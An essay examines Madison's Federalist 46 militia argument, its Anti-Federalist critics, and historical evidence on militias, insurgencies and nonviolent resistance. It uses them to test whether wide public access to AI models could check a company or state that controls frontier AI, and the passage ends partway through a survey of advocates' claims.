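# Madison's militia argument and public access to AI as a check on concentrated power

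## What did Madison argue, and what is the AI version of the argument?

James Madison, later the fourth president of the United States, published *Federalist 46* on 29 January 1788 to persuade Americans to adopt the proposed Constitution. He argued that a federal army could not subdue the country, because a far larger militia of armed citizens, led by the state governments, would oppose it. Americans have quoted the passage ever since, mostly in debates about guns. Recently, some people who worry that one company or government might come to control the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) have applied Madison's reasoning to it. They argue that if everyone has access to capable AI, nobody can use AI to dominate everyone else.

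Whether the AI version of Madison's argument is right depends on whether the things he could take for granted in 1788 have any counterpart in AI. His argument is narrower than people usually think, and it relies on more assumptions.

### The fear of standing armies

A standing army is a professional force that a government keeps even in peacetime. Political writers in Britain and America generally regarded such armies as a tool of tyrants. According to the University of Louisville's introduction to the Federalist essays on the subject, fear of a standing army was among the most persistent objections to the Constitution. The usual alternative was the militia, made up of ordinary men each state enrolled for part-time military duty.

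The Constitution allowed Congress to raise armies of any size, in peace or war, but not to approve money for them for more than two years at a time. Congress could also organise, arm and discipline the militia. The states kept the right to appoint the militia's officers and to train the men by Congress's rules.

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the Constitution, thought this would lead to despotism. One of them, writing in New York as Brutus, called the power to raise armies "indefinite and unlimited" in *Brutus 8* (1788), and asked what independence the states would have left when they could command neither money nor troops except at Congress's will. A week later, *Brutus 9* compared the plan with the Articles of Confederation, the looser agreement then in force. Under the Articles, Congress needed the assent of nine of the thirteen states to raise troops. It then had to ask the state legislatures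 to supply them, and a legislature that disapproved could refuse. The new Constitution let Congress act "without the intervention of any other body between them and the people". Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that drafted the Constitution, had proposed a limit on peacetime troops there and lost. In *Genuine Information VII* (1788), he complained that the plan gave standing armies an "express and constitutional sanction".

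### Madison's argument, step by step

Most of Madison's *Federalist 46* is about politics rather than fighting. Madison argued that the people would side with the states in any contest with the federal government, because they would know their state officials personally, look to the states for most public jobs and deal with them over everyday business. If Congress overreached, at first citizens might refuse to cooperate with federal officers, governors would show their displeasure, and legislatures would put legal obstacles in the way. Several neighbouring states acting together could create obstructions that the federal government "would hardly be willing to encounter".

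Madison argued that a broad federal attack on the states' authority would alarm all of them. They would write to one another, agree on a plan of resistance and, if Congress did not back down, resort to force, as the colonies had against Britain. He thought the states would have better odds than the colonies, which had been the less numerous part of the empire. Congress would be one set of representatives against thirteen, and the voters who had elected them all would side with the thirteen.

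Madison turned to the army only after this. A critic might answer that the federal government could build up its forces before striking. Madison found this absurd, because the people would have to elect an unbroken succession of traitors, all following one fixed plan, and silently watch "the gathering storm" while continuing to pay for it. He still granted the supposition, and imagined an army as large as the country's resources allowed and "entirely at the devotion" of the federal government.

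Madison wrote that, by the best computation, a country's standing army could not exceed one hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of those able to bear arms. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 men. They would face a militia of "near half a million" armed men, led by officers from their own ranks, fighting for their own liberties and directed by governments they trusted. Madison doubted that a regular army so outnumbered could ever conquer such a militia.

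Madison's figures are roughly consistent. The two fractions imply that a quarter of the population could fight. An army of 25,000 to 30,000 implies a population of 2.5 to 3 million, and so 625,000 to 750,000 potential fighters, most of whom Madison put in the militia. The militia would outnumber the army by about 17 to 20 to one. This ratio comes from limiting the army to one hundredth of the population, a limit that exists because soldiers are people whom others must feed and pay. The ratio holds even with a loyal army and ambitious masters, both of which Madison had already conceded.

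The ceiling was an estimate, and later governments exceeded it. The gun-rights scholar David Kopel pointed out in *Federalist No. 46*, a 2010 commentary for Constituting America, that the US military included about 6 percent of the population in 1945. If a quarter of the population can fight, as Madison's fractions imply, that leaves about three potential militiamen for each soldier.

Madison finished with an argument that he thought "altogether conclusive". If the federal government depends sufficiently on the people, that dependence will restrain it from schemes they dislike. If it does not, it will lack their confidence, and the state governments, with the people's support, will easily defeat it.

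The argument is valid in form because the two cases cover every possibility and both end well. Any flaw is in the second case, where Madison infers that a government people do not trust will be weak. That inference holds only as long as a government needs people's trust to get soldiers, taxes and obedience, as governments plainly did in 1788.

### Whom did Madison mean by the militia?

Lawyers have argued over this question for decades. It matters for AI because the answer determines whether handing out weapons was ever supposed to be enough to check concentrated power.

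In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to keep a gun at home. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, cited Madison's half million citizens as evidence that "militia" meant all the men physically able to act together for the common defence. The law professor Michael Dorf objected to this reading in *Federalist 46 and the Second Amendment* (2018). He accepted that people of the period could use the word so broadly, but argued that Madison did not, because the men in this passage serve in organised state militias under officers the states appoint.

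Dennis Henigan, a lawyer for a gun-control group, had made the point at greater length in *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment* (1991). The law professor Sanford Levinson had suggested that armed citizens were themselves a check on both state and federal government. Henigan replied that Levinson had confused the militia with its members. The colonies drafted white men from 18 up to 45 or 60, usually made them train for four to eight days a year, and fined those who stayed away or neglected their equipment. Listing the men liable for this duty doesn't define the militia, just as listing the member countries doesn't define the United Nations.

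Kopel is on the opposite political side from Henigan but agrees with him about what Madison meant. Kopel argues that Madison expected the states to lead any armed resistance and never imagined that a lone individual could declare the government tyrannical and start shooting. Because the two agree on this despite their opposing politics, the reading is probably reliable.

Madison's remarks on Europe support the view that organisation matters as well as arms. He observed that European governments were afraid to trust their people with arms, but said only that it was "not certain" that people with arms alone would fail to free themselves. If they also had local governments of their own choosing, and militia officers appointed by those governments, he affirmed "with the greatest assurance" that every tyranny in Europe would soon fall. The weapons are the same in both cases, so the organisation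 accounts for all his added confidence.

Madison did not expect Americans ever to need the experiment. They would first have to submit blindly to a "long train of insidious measures", and he thought it insulting to suggest they would.

### Hamilton's version

Alexander Hamilton, Madison's main co-author in the Federalist series, had discussed some of the same questions a month earlier in *The Federalist 28* (1787). He began from the worst case, in which elected representatives betray the people who chose them and the people have only their original right of self-defence left. He wanted to establish when that right is of any practical use.

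He thought it was worth little in a single state with no lower governments. The citizens must rush "tumultuously to arms, without concert, without system, without resource". The usurpers have the forms of legal authority and can often crush the opposition before it has properly begun. A small territory makes this easier, because the rulers learn of preparations sooner and can move their troops more quickly to where trouble starts.

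A large federation reverses most of this. State legislatures have better information than private citizens and can spot a danger at a distance. They already hold civil power and the people's confidence, so they can adopt a regular plan of resistance and combine with one another. Distance also helps, because if the army puts down one state, others far away can raise fresh forces, and when the army marches off to meet them, the first state can rise again. Hamilton added a point missing from Madison's essay, that the federal and state governments are rivals, each ready to check the other, so the people can use either one against the other if it invades their rights.

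In *The Federalist 29* (1788), Hamilton was less optimistic than Madison about the quality of the militia. He wrote that training every citizen to a soldier's standard would be futile and harmful, and that the lost labour alone would cost the country nearly as much each year as the civil governments of all the states combined. The most one could ask of the people at large was that they own proper arms and assemble once or twice a year for inspection. For real military use, Hamilton wanted a "select corps of moderate extent". He argued that no army could threaten liberty if such a corps existed, because the army would face citizens "little if at all inferior" to its own soldiers in discipline and skill with weapons.

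Hamilton's plan is sensible, but it gives up the numbers Madison relies on. Madison gets half a million men by including nearly everybody, while Hamilton's trained men are a match for regulars because they are a select group. An army of 30,000 would be more formidable against a select corps of moderate extent than against half a million citizens. Neither essay describes a militia that is both as large as Madison's and as good as Hamilton's.

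### Five conditions

Between them the two writers relied on five conditions.

Madison's argument first requires that the army be small compared with the people who would resist it. Hamilton explained that it would stay relatively small because an army's size depends on the country's resources, and as those resources grow, "the population and natural strength of the community" will grow in proportion. A larger army would therefore face more people who might oppose it.

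Madison's argument depends on an unstated parity premise, that each citizen's weapon is roughly as good as each soldier's. Without it, you can't predict the winner by counting heads. The premise was reasonable for muskets, which militiamen had to supply for themselves. It is much less reasonable for later weapons, and Scalia conceded in *Heller* that perhaps "no amount of small arms could be useful against modern-day bombers and tanks". Even in 1788, equal weapons did not make militiamen equal to regular soldiers. Elsewhere in the Federalist series, according to the University of Louisville's introduction, Publius (the series' shared pen name) argued that only a regular army can defeat a regular army, and that militias alone would have lost the War of Independence. Madison, also writing as Publius, cited that war as proof of what armed Americans could do. Militias' later record against regular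 troops is mixed.

Madison and Hamilton wrote most about the condition of organisation. Somebody has to decide when to resist, tell everyone and coordinate what they do. In 1788 the state governments could do this. They are the model for what may be called an intermediate body, an institution that stands between individuals and the central power and can organise resistance to that power.

The argument also requires the build-up to be slow and visible enough for people to react before it is complete. Madison was thinking of elections and of a public that would notice what it was paying for. The two-year limit on army funding also meant that Congress had to debate the question publicly at regular intervals.

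Finally, Madison's argument relies on dependence twice. In the first half of his either/or, the federal government depends on the people for votes. In the second half, it has escaped the voters but is still weak because it needs recruits, taxes and everyday cooperation. If the dependence is strong enough, it restrains a government by itself, regardless of which side has more military force. The other four conditions matter most when elections have failed.

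### The Anti-Federalist reply

The Anti-Federalists had a good answer to Madison, and they gave it without disputing his arithmetic. They said the Constitution let the federal government arm and organise the same militia that was supposed to check it.

Luther Martin argued in *Genuine Information* (1788) that a government that wants to take away its citizens' freedom keeps a standing army and leaves the militia "in a situation as contemptible as possible". Congress could do this without seizing anyone's musket, by leaving the militia unorganised and untrained, and citizens might even thank it for sparing them the drills. A state could not easily repair the damage, because the first one to make its militia fit to resist would appear to be preparing a rebellion, and Congress would send in troops.

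George Mason raised the same fear in the Virginia ratifying convention on 14 June 1788. He recalled that a colonial governor had once advised the British Parliament to disarm the Americans unnoticed, through disuse and neglect. Mason warned that Congress might let the militia perish "in order to have a pretence of establishing a standing army". The states' right to appoint officers did not reassure such critics. The essay now known as *Antifederalist No. 28* questions the value of that right if Congress can arm or disarm the men as it pleases. Hamilton's select corps also alarmed these critics. John Smilie of Pennsylvania, whom the Tenth Amendment Center quotes in *Who are the militia?*, predicted that a select militia would in effect be a standing army, and that once it existed the rest of the people might lose their arms.

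At the Virginia ratifying convention, Madison replied that the power to arm the militia was concurrent, meaning that the states kept it even though Congress had gained it. Henigan reports that John Marshall, the future chief justice, made a similar point by asking whether Virginia could not import arms and give them to its own militiamen. Patrick Henry thought the matter too important to rest on an implication. He said the clause divided the powers between the federal and state governments, and warned that "implication will not save you, when a strong army of veterans comes upon you".

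Madison also told the convention in that debate that the states had neglected the militia while they had sole charge of it, and had left it "unfit for immediate service". Henry agreed that after a succession of Virginia laws on the subject, the militia was still far from fully armed. Madison's remark fits poorly with his essay of less than five months earlier, in which he counted on half a million citizens with arms in their hands.

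Brutus objected to any state-led check. *Brutus 10* argues that state legislatures have no lawful way to stop Congress from using powers the Constitution grants it. They could check Congress only by stirring up the people to resist constitutional laws, and such checks "oftner destroy all government" than correct it. Brutus also feared that an army might overthrow the government it served, as Caesar's had.

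The Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, followed in 1791. Henigan reads it as an answer to Martin, Mason and Henry that guards the state militias against federal hostility or apathy. The same worry applies to any check of this type, because if the powerful party supplies the weapons or can stop people from organising, the check lasts only as long as that party allows.

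### The AI version

Restating the argument for AI requires a few terms. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Its developer trains it by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, which in practice means specialised chips and the electricity to power them.

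People outside the developer can use a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on its provider's computers and the user sends it requests over the internet, as users of ChatGPT do. The provider sets the terms and can change them or end access. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it. An open-weight model is a little like a musket kept at home, while hosted access is more like a musket borrowed from someone else's armoury. The comparison somewhat overstates the independence that an open-weight model gives, since a musket needs only powder and shot, while a large model needs more compute than most households own.

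Here, a "standing power" is a developer or state that controls the most capable models and the compute to run them. It corresponds to the regular army in Madison's argument. A "check" is anything that keeps a standing power from overreaching or makes the attempt fail, whether by deterring, resisting, exposing or out-bargaining it. The definition covers more than armed force because Madison's own list of remedies began with refusal to cooperate.

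The AI version of the argument then runs as follows.

1. A standing power could try to use its AI to dominate everyone else.
2. The people who would oppose it are so many that together they can put far more AI to work than it can. (Numbers)
3. The AI they hold is roughly as capable as the standing power's own, so the larger total wins. (Comparable arms)
4. Institutions that people trust can direct all this AI toward a common defence. (Organisation)
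5. An attempt at domination takes long enough, and shows clearly enough, for those institutions to act in time. (Warning)
6. The standing power still needs things from other people, such as work, money, votes or obedience, and they can withhold them. (Dependence)

Therefore, if capable AI is widely held, a standing power that tries to dominate everyone else will fail, so a sensible one will not try.

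In conversation, people usually shorten the argument to the claim that if everyone has good AI, nobody can take over. This version includes the premises about numbers and comparable arms but omits the rest. Madison would have found it incomplete, because he was not sure that armed Europeans could overthrow their rulers without local governments of their own.

Madison's premise about numbers also means something different for AI. He could compare forces by counting people because each soldier was one person. The owner of an AI system can run as many copies as they have compute for, so a company with a few thousand employees and a great many chips may field more AI workers than a large country full of people with laptops. Unlike the armies in Hamilton's reasoning, such a force isn't tied to the size of a population. Comparing the two sides therefore requires measuring how much AI each can actually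 run, rather than how many people each has.

The argument also needs a premise about how the benefits and harms of release compare before it can justify a policy of releasing model weights. Someone can accept that widely held AI restrains the powerful and still oppose releasing a given model because it would help criminals as well as defenders. It is also possible to doubt that the check is decisive but favour release for other reasons, or because a weak check is better than none.

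Finally, the kind of check needed depends on who the standing power is. Madison had only a government in mind, whereas an AI developer is a company. It has no police or army, and it depends on customers, investors, staff and the permission of the state where it operates. A check on a developer can therefore be fairly mild. If customers can switch to an open-weight model that is nearly as good, the developer loses much of its power to dictate terms without anyone having to resist it. If it does overreach, courts and regulators can step in.

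A state is harder to check than a developer. It can tax, conscript and imprison people, and it can order developers on its territory to hand over their models or cut off its opponents' access to them. It can also outlaw private possession of open-weight models, much as Martin feared Congress would disarm the militia. But a democratic state publishes budgets and holds elections, while a private company can train a model without telling the public. The public may therefore get the warning Madison counted on more easily from a government than from a developer.

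Hamilton's remark about the two scales fits this situation better than anything in *Federalist 46*. As long as developers and states are rivals, people can use one against the other. They lose that option if a state takes control of its leading developer, or if a developer takes control of the state.

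## Did armed citizens check standing armies as Madison expected?

No American government has tried to rule the whole country by force, so Madison's argument has never been fully tested, though parts of it have. Americans fought regular armies with militia twice in Madison's lifetime, and the country later built the kind of permanent army he thought its people would never pay for. Elsewhere, rebels and protesters have challenged much stronger governments hundreds of times, and political scientists have counted how often they won.

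### Militias in the early republic

The militia's record in the War of Independence was uneven. On 19 April 1775, Massachusetts militiamen drove a British column back from Concord to Boston and inflicted more than 250 casualties. At Camden, South Carolina, in August 1780, most of the militia in the American line ran, many without firing, and left the regulars to fight alone. George Washington had told Congress in 1776 that depending on militia meant resting on "a broken staff".

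Militiamen did better when commanders asked less of them. At Cowpens in January 1781, Daniel Morgan put them in front of his regulars and asked them to fire two volleys before withdrawing. They were probably most useful away from the big battles, where they policed their own districts, intimidated loyalists and ambushed British supply parties. The British often controlled only the ground their troops were standing on. But it took American regulars and a French army and fleet to force the surrender at Yorktown, which effectively ended the war.

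In the next important case, militiamen served on the government's side. Farmers in western Pennsylvania resisted a federal tax on whiskey, and in July 1794 several hundred armed men, many of them from local militia companies, burned the house of the regional tax inspector. The regular army was small and mostly busy on the north-western frontier. President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia. The rebels dispersed before this force reached them.

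The whiskey rebels had muskets as good as their opponents' and some local organisation, but no state government behind them. Madison could fairly reply that an elected Congress had passed the tax, and that he had never claimed every aggrieved district would win. But the episode supports the Anti-Federalists' point that the militia served whoever had the authority to call it out, and the Constitution had given that authority to the federal government as well as to the states.

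Madison was president when the British marched on Washington in August 1814. At Bladensburg, Maryland, about 4,500 British troops met roughly 6,000 Americans, most of them militiamen. The militia fled, while about 500 sailors and marines held out until the British outflanked them. That night the British burned the Capitol and the president's house.

The militia's numbers counted only when someone could assemble the men and give them a task they could manage. The country's militia rolls held several hundred thousand names in 1814, but the government got only a few thousand men to Bladensburg in time. The odds there were nowhere near the 17 to one or better that Madison had relied on in 1788. Three weeks later, militiamen who had been able to dig in helped turn the same British army away from Baltimore.

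In 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut, who opposed the war with Britain, refused Madison's call for their militias. They claimed the right to judge whether the Constitution's grounds for a call existed. Their refusal was the episode of that war closest to the non-cooperation Madison had described in *Federalist 46*, and it worked against his own administration. The Supreme Court later rejected the governors' claim, ruling in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) that the decision belongs to the president alone.

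### The permanent army

The Civil War came closest to the contest Madison had imagined. To defend slavery, eleven state governments raised troops, appointed officers and coordinated a war against the federal government, and they lost. Most of the other states stayed loyal and supplied regiments to the federal side, whereas Madison's arithmetic depended on nearly all the states resisting together.

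Madison also predicted that the people would never consent to a long military build-up. Kopel, in a Constituting America commentary, judges that he was right for about a century and a half. After the Civil War, and again after the First World War, the government quickly demobilised, leaving an army no bigger than that of a middling European power. The Cold War ended this pattern, and the United States has kept a large permanent military ever since.

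In 2010, Kopel put the U.S. military, counting reserves, at about one percent of the population, which is Madison's ceiling. In a major war the military exceeds that ceiling, and by more than Kopel allowed. His figure for 1945, 8 million people or 6 percent of the population, is roughly the size of the Army alone. With the other services, about 12 million people were in uniform, or nearly 9 percent, which leaves about two potential militiamen for each soldier rather than three.

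Madison was more wrong about whether the public would consent to a large standing army than about how large it could become. Congress openly and repeatedly funded the Cold War military, and voters kept electing people who supported it because they feared the Soviet Union more than their own army. Because the Constitution limits how long army funding can last, the public had regular warning of the buildup, as intended, and still approved it.

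The states' ability to resist also changed when their militias became the National Guard, which the federal government largely pays for and can take over. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used his state's Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent in regular troops and took the whole Arkansas Guard away from the governor by placing it under federal command. Eisenhower used this power against a bad cause, but it would also work against a good one.

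In Kopel's account, money did even more to weaken the states. State and local governments still had far more employees than the federal government in 2008–09, about 14.8 million against 4.3 million including active-duty troops, so Madison was right about where most public jobs would be. But in 1936 the Supreme Court let Congress spend money for purposes beyond its listed powers, and the states came to rely on federal grants. Kopel argues that formal southern resistance to school desegregation ended when the Civil Rights Act of 1964 cut off federal education money to segregated schools, rather than when troops arrived. Madison had expected the federal government to depend on the states' cooperation, but by the 1960s the states also depended on federal money, which the federal government could withhold to pressure them.

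The United States has had a large standing army for some eighty years without becoming a dictatorship, and it still holds elections. A small army therefore can't be what has restrained the government in that time.

### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

A different explanation for the militia's decline is that weapons changed. The novelist George Orwell gave the best-known version in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945). He proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He put tanks, battleships and bombers in the first group, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades in the second.

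Orwell's main example was the musket. It was reasonably effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere, and he thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but it was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After the rifle, Orwell argued, every military development favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest. He counted five states that could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945.

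The atomic bomb seemed likely to continue this trend, because only three or four countries could afford the industrial effort. Orwell expected a few super-states to refrain from using the bomb on one another and to threaten people who could not retaliate. He thought a bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have "plunged us back into barbarism".

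Orwell's rule was that a simple weapon gives "claws to the weak" only as long as there is no answer to it, a condition people often leave out. The rule therefore concerns the gap between what ordinary people can get and what the state can use against them, as well as the weapon's price. It is also hard to apply to an open-weight AI model, which is expensive to create but cheap to copy.

The Supreme Court faced the same gap in *Heller*. One objection was that if the government may ban the weapons most useful in war, such as fully automatic rifles, the right to bear arms seems to have lost its connection to the militia. Scalia conceded that small arms might be useless against bombers and tanks, and that modern developments had "limited the degree of fit" between the militia clause and the right, but he replied that this could not change the Court's reading of the right. The Court thus kept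 the individual right to a gun while accepting that armed citizens might no longer be able to check a standing army as Madison expected.

A 2018 opinion article in The Federalist, an online magazine unconnected with Madison's essays, attacked this answer from the gun-rights side. Under the heading "You Can't Protect Freedom With a Slingshot", it argued that Scalia had rejected the most important reason for the amendment. The complaint is consistent, since anyone who wants private arms to hold off an army has to want arms that match the army's. But few people would accept private ownership of tanks and bombers, so the parity premise has few defenders when it comes to heavy weapons.

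### Why governments began losing to insurgents

Most of Europe's colonies became independent in the thirty years after 1945, some of them after guerrilla wars against states with tanks and bombers. By Orwell's rule alone, rebels should have done worse as armies became more expensive, and in 1945 he wrote that the outlook for subject peoples was "still more hopeless".

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, measured the change using 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and at least 100 casualties on each side. They included only wars in which the rebels used guerrilla warfare, meaning hit-and-run attacks by small groups that avoid direct battle and seek civilian support. They counted a war as a win for the government if it destroyed the insurgency or ended the war without political concessions, and as a draw if it conceded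 some of the rebels' demands.

Great powers won nearly 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. For other states, the figure fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. These percentages count draws as government defeats, so they overstate how often rebels won outright. Even so, the change is the opposite of what Orwell expected.

Lyall and Wilson blame mechanisation. Armies before 1914 bought, demanded or stole much of their food and fodder from the people around them. This contact taught soldiers the local languages and quarrels, and helped them tell rebels from everyone else. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and travels in vehicles, so its soldiers learn less about the local people. Because it can't identify the insurgents, it also punishes innocent people, which gives them less reason to stay out of the rebellion.

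Their statistical tests are consistent with this account. Among wars after 1917, moving from the least to the most mechanised category of army reduced the estimated chance of a government win by 50 percent, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 89 percent. A state's overall material power predicted victory in the earlier era but not the later one. Mountainous terrain, which people often think helps guerrillas, made no detectable difference.

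Since 1945, states that deployed more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while states that did not won 41 of 103. This is the most striking comparison but also one of the weakest, because governments may send helicopters to wars they are already finding difficult. The main measure of mechanisation avoids some of this problem because Lyall and Wilson took it from the year before each war began.

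Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 101st Air Assault Division had about 68 soldiers per vehicle and made 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The force built around the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division had 75 percent more soldiers but averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. Officers told the researchers that useful information came from walking around and talking to people. Lyall and Wilson, one of whom had served as a divisional planner in Iraq, call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive.

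The political scientist Paul MacDonald argues instead that the same decline came from changes in the politics of these wars, not from a fundamental change in the wars themselves. Colonial governments in the nineteenth century had strong political will, local collaborators, little international opposition and the freedom to choose their battles. Aronson, Huth and colleagues (2015) object to the wider tendency to play down military strength in civil wars, and argue that rebels' material capabilities affect whether they win. Weapons may therefore still matter a good deal, even if rebels don't need to match the state's.

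The insurgents who won were often in a different position from Madison's militia, which makes their victories weaker evidence for his argument. In Lyall and Wilson's data for the years after 1917, being a foreign occupier cut a government's estimated chance of winning by 59 percent. Substantial outside help for the rebels, meaning both aid and a refuge across a border, cut it by 87 percent. An occupier can decide that the war isn't worth the trouble and go home, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. A domestic tyrant has nowhere to withdraw to and may expect prison or death after a defeat.

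The successful insurgents won by making control hard to sustain and waiting, whereas Madison expected half a million armed citizens to defeat the army in open battle through superior numbers. The insurgents' strategy worked largely because the army could not rule people it did not understand. An army that could get the information it needed without the population's help would not have that handicap.

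### Campaigns without weapons

There is also a large and disputed body of evidence on Madison's first remedy, refusal to cooperate. Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and concluded that the nonviolent ones had been more than twice as effective. Nearly all the campaigns sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede.

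Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 2019 in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*. Among 565 completed campaigns, 51 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. A campaign generally counted as a success if it brought down the government or won the territory's independence within a year of the campaign's peak.

Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is that more people will join a strike or a march than will take up arms, and that a large and varied movement is more likely to include people whom soldiers, officials and business owners know or sympathise with. Some of those soldiers, officials and owners then stop supporting the government. Chenoweth's examples include Serbia in 2000, where security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators, and South Africa, where many white business owners came to support the anti-apartheid movement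 after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In both cases the government still had its weapons but no longer had enough people willing to do what it wanted.

The statistical case for nonviolence is weaker than its fame suggests. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main models and reproduced the estimates, but in three of them the effect of nonviolence by itself was not statistically significant. The book had reported those three results as highly significant because, as a footnote explained, nonviolence and the number of participants were significant when tested together.

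Dworschak worries more about missing cases. A violent rebellion that fails usually leaves news reports and casualties, while a peaceful movement that fails early may leave almost no record. An earlier critic, Fabrice Lehoucq, listed 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the dataset had missed some cases but suggested that Lehoucq might have used different criteria for including them. When Dworschak simulated such gaps, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding.

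Chenoweth and Stephan had anticipated the problem and tested an extreme scenario with a huge number of additional nonviolent failures. Violent campaigns still did not succeed at a higher rate. But the test only compared success rates, without adjusting for other differences between the campaigns. Those differences could matter, because campaigners choose their methods partly according to what they face.

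In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) found that Chenoweth and Stephan's book had misreported some results in its own favour, and that modest changes to the models removed nonviolence's advantage. They concluded that the cross-national evidence gives no clear basis for calling nonviolence substantially more effective, but doesn't show that it backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. In August they released a working paper, which Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page lists as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

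Nonviolent and violent revolutions have both been failing more often. Chenoweth reports that since 2010 fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions have succeeded, and 8 percent of violent ones. Chenoweth mostly blames the movements, which have become smaller and rely too much on street demonstrations when strikes would hurt the government more. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Race Maksimovic (2026), in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, puts more weight on governments, which have adapted their methods of repression, and observes that movements that topple a dictator struggle to secure democracy afterwards.

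The claim that peaceful campaigns are twice as effective as violent ones now looks too strong. The individual cases still support a more modest conclusion, that citizens do not always need comparable arms to bring down a government. Unarmed people have repeatedly done so when the government had every military advantage.

### The argument from deterrence

Defenders of the armed citizen can reasonably reply that militiamen need only make domination more trouble than it is worth, not defeat an army. Kopel cites the armed campaign against British rule in Palestine in 1946–47, and the insurgencies in Vietnam and Afghanistan support the same point. An American government trying to occupy its own cities would have to find its enemies among a population that owns a great many guns.

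Kopel concedes that armed civilians could never defeat a tyrant's nuclear weapons. He answers that using them on Americans might so outrage the military that it would depose the tyrant. This may well be true, but the check would then be the soldiers' refusal, which would work whether or not the civilians had rifles.

The other half of the reply is that successful deterrence leaves no visible record. If a president never considers seizing power because the attempt would be bloody, historians have no battle to study. Counting wars and uprisings therefore misses every case in which the fear of resistance prevented an attempt. This objection is correct, and it applies to any study that starts from open conflicts, including both large datasets above.

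The absence of tyranny in the United States has too many possible explanations to show that armed citizens prevented it. Kopel credits American federalism and gun culture. Elections, courts and an officer corps that expects to obey civilians would have produced the same result. Britain and Japan have also remained democracies since 1945 with far fewer privately owned guns, so widespread gun ownership isn't necessary to prevent tyranny. It could still help, but the American record isn't enough to determine how much.

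Armed citizens also deterred other people from exercising their rights. In Wilmington, North Carolina, in November 1898, armed white supremacists overthrew the elected city government, in which black citizens held office, and killed many black residents. Neither the state nor the federal government reversed the coup. Widely held weapons gave power to whoever was best organised to use them, and in Wilmington that group used its power to destroy self-government.

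### Which of the five conditions did the work?

The number of armed citizens mattered little on its own. Having many men enrolled in the militia did not save Washington in 1814, and elections continued even after the post-war army grew larger than Madison would have thought safe. Large numbers did help movements whose members could strike, refuse orders or persuade soldiers' families, but they helped because the government needed those members.

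Arms comparable to an army's were useful to citizens in the age of the musket but have become less decisive since. Guerrillas with inferior weapons have forced great powers to leave, though those powers were usually foreign and the guerrillas often had outside help. Some minimum of capability probably matters, as Aronson and his colleagues' argument would imply, but citizens don't seem to need to match the army.

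The evidence that organisation mattered is stronger. The whiskey rebels had no state government behind them and collapsed, while the New England governors led state governments and could refuse a president in wartime. But organisation can serve either side. The states helped put down the Whiskey Rebellion, and most of them fought for the federal government in the Civil War. Warning fell furthest short of what Madison expected, because after 1945 the public watched the army grow, understood what it was paying for and agreed to it.

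Dependence explains the outcomes best, including cases that the balance of weapons cannot explain, such as Serbia in 2000. It also explains the defeat of southern resistance to desegregation, where the states gave way because they depended on federal money. A government's dependence on its people does not guarantee that they can check it, since many regimes since 2010 have survived very large protests by keeping enough soldiers and officials loyal. Dependence also helped citizens resist only because armies and governments consisted of people who could refuse to cooperate, which may be less true of a government that can automate their work.

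## By what means could public access to AI restrain a developer or a state?

People who want capable AI in public hands give several reasons, most of which have little to do with tyranny. Some want cheaper software or a stronger country, and others want to own the tools they rely on. Any of these might be worth having even if it restrained nobody. Public access is a check only if people can use it to restrain a standing power, and advocates often don't say how people would do that.

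### What the advocates claim

Open Source Defense's *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment* (2026) borrows most directly from the gun debate. The gun-rights group grants that AI is dangerous but denies that it therefore needs regulating. It thinks people usually defend technology under the First Amendment, which protects speech, and that the Second becomes "the better fit" as technology grows more dangerous. It reads the Second Amendment as resting on the idea that many people should hold dangerous technology, and that the benefits will take care of the harms. Its main evidence is the internet, which governments mostly left alone and which the group credits with at least tens of trillions of dollars in benefits to consumers. It thinks government control over AI companies' models could be worse for freedom than any gun-control law. It wants the AI companies to sue, but never describes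 citizens using AI to resist a government.

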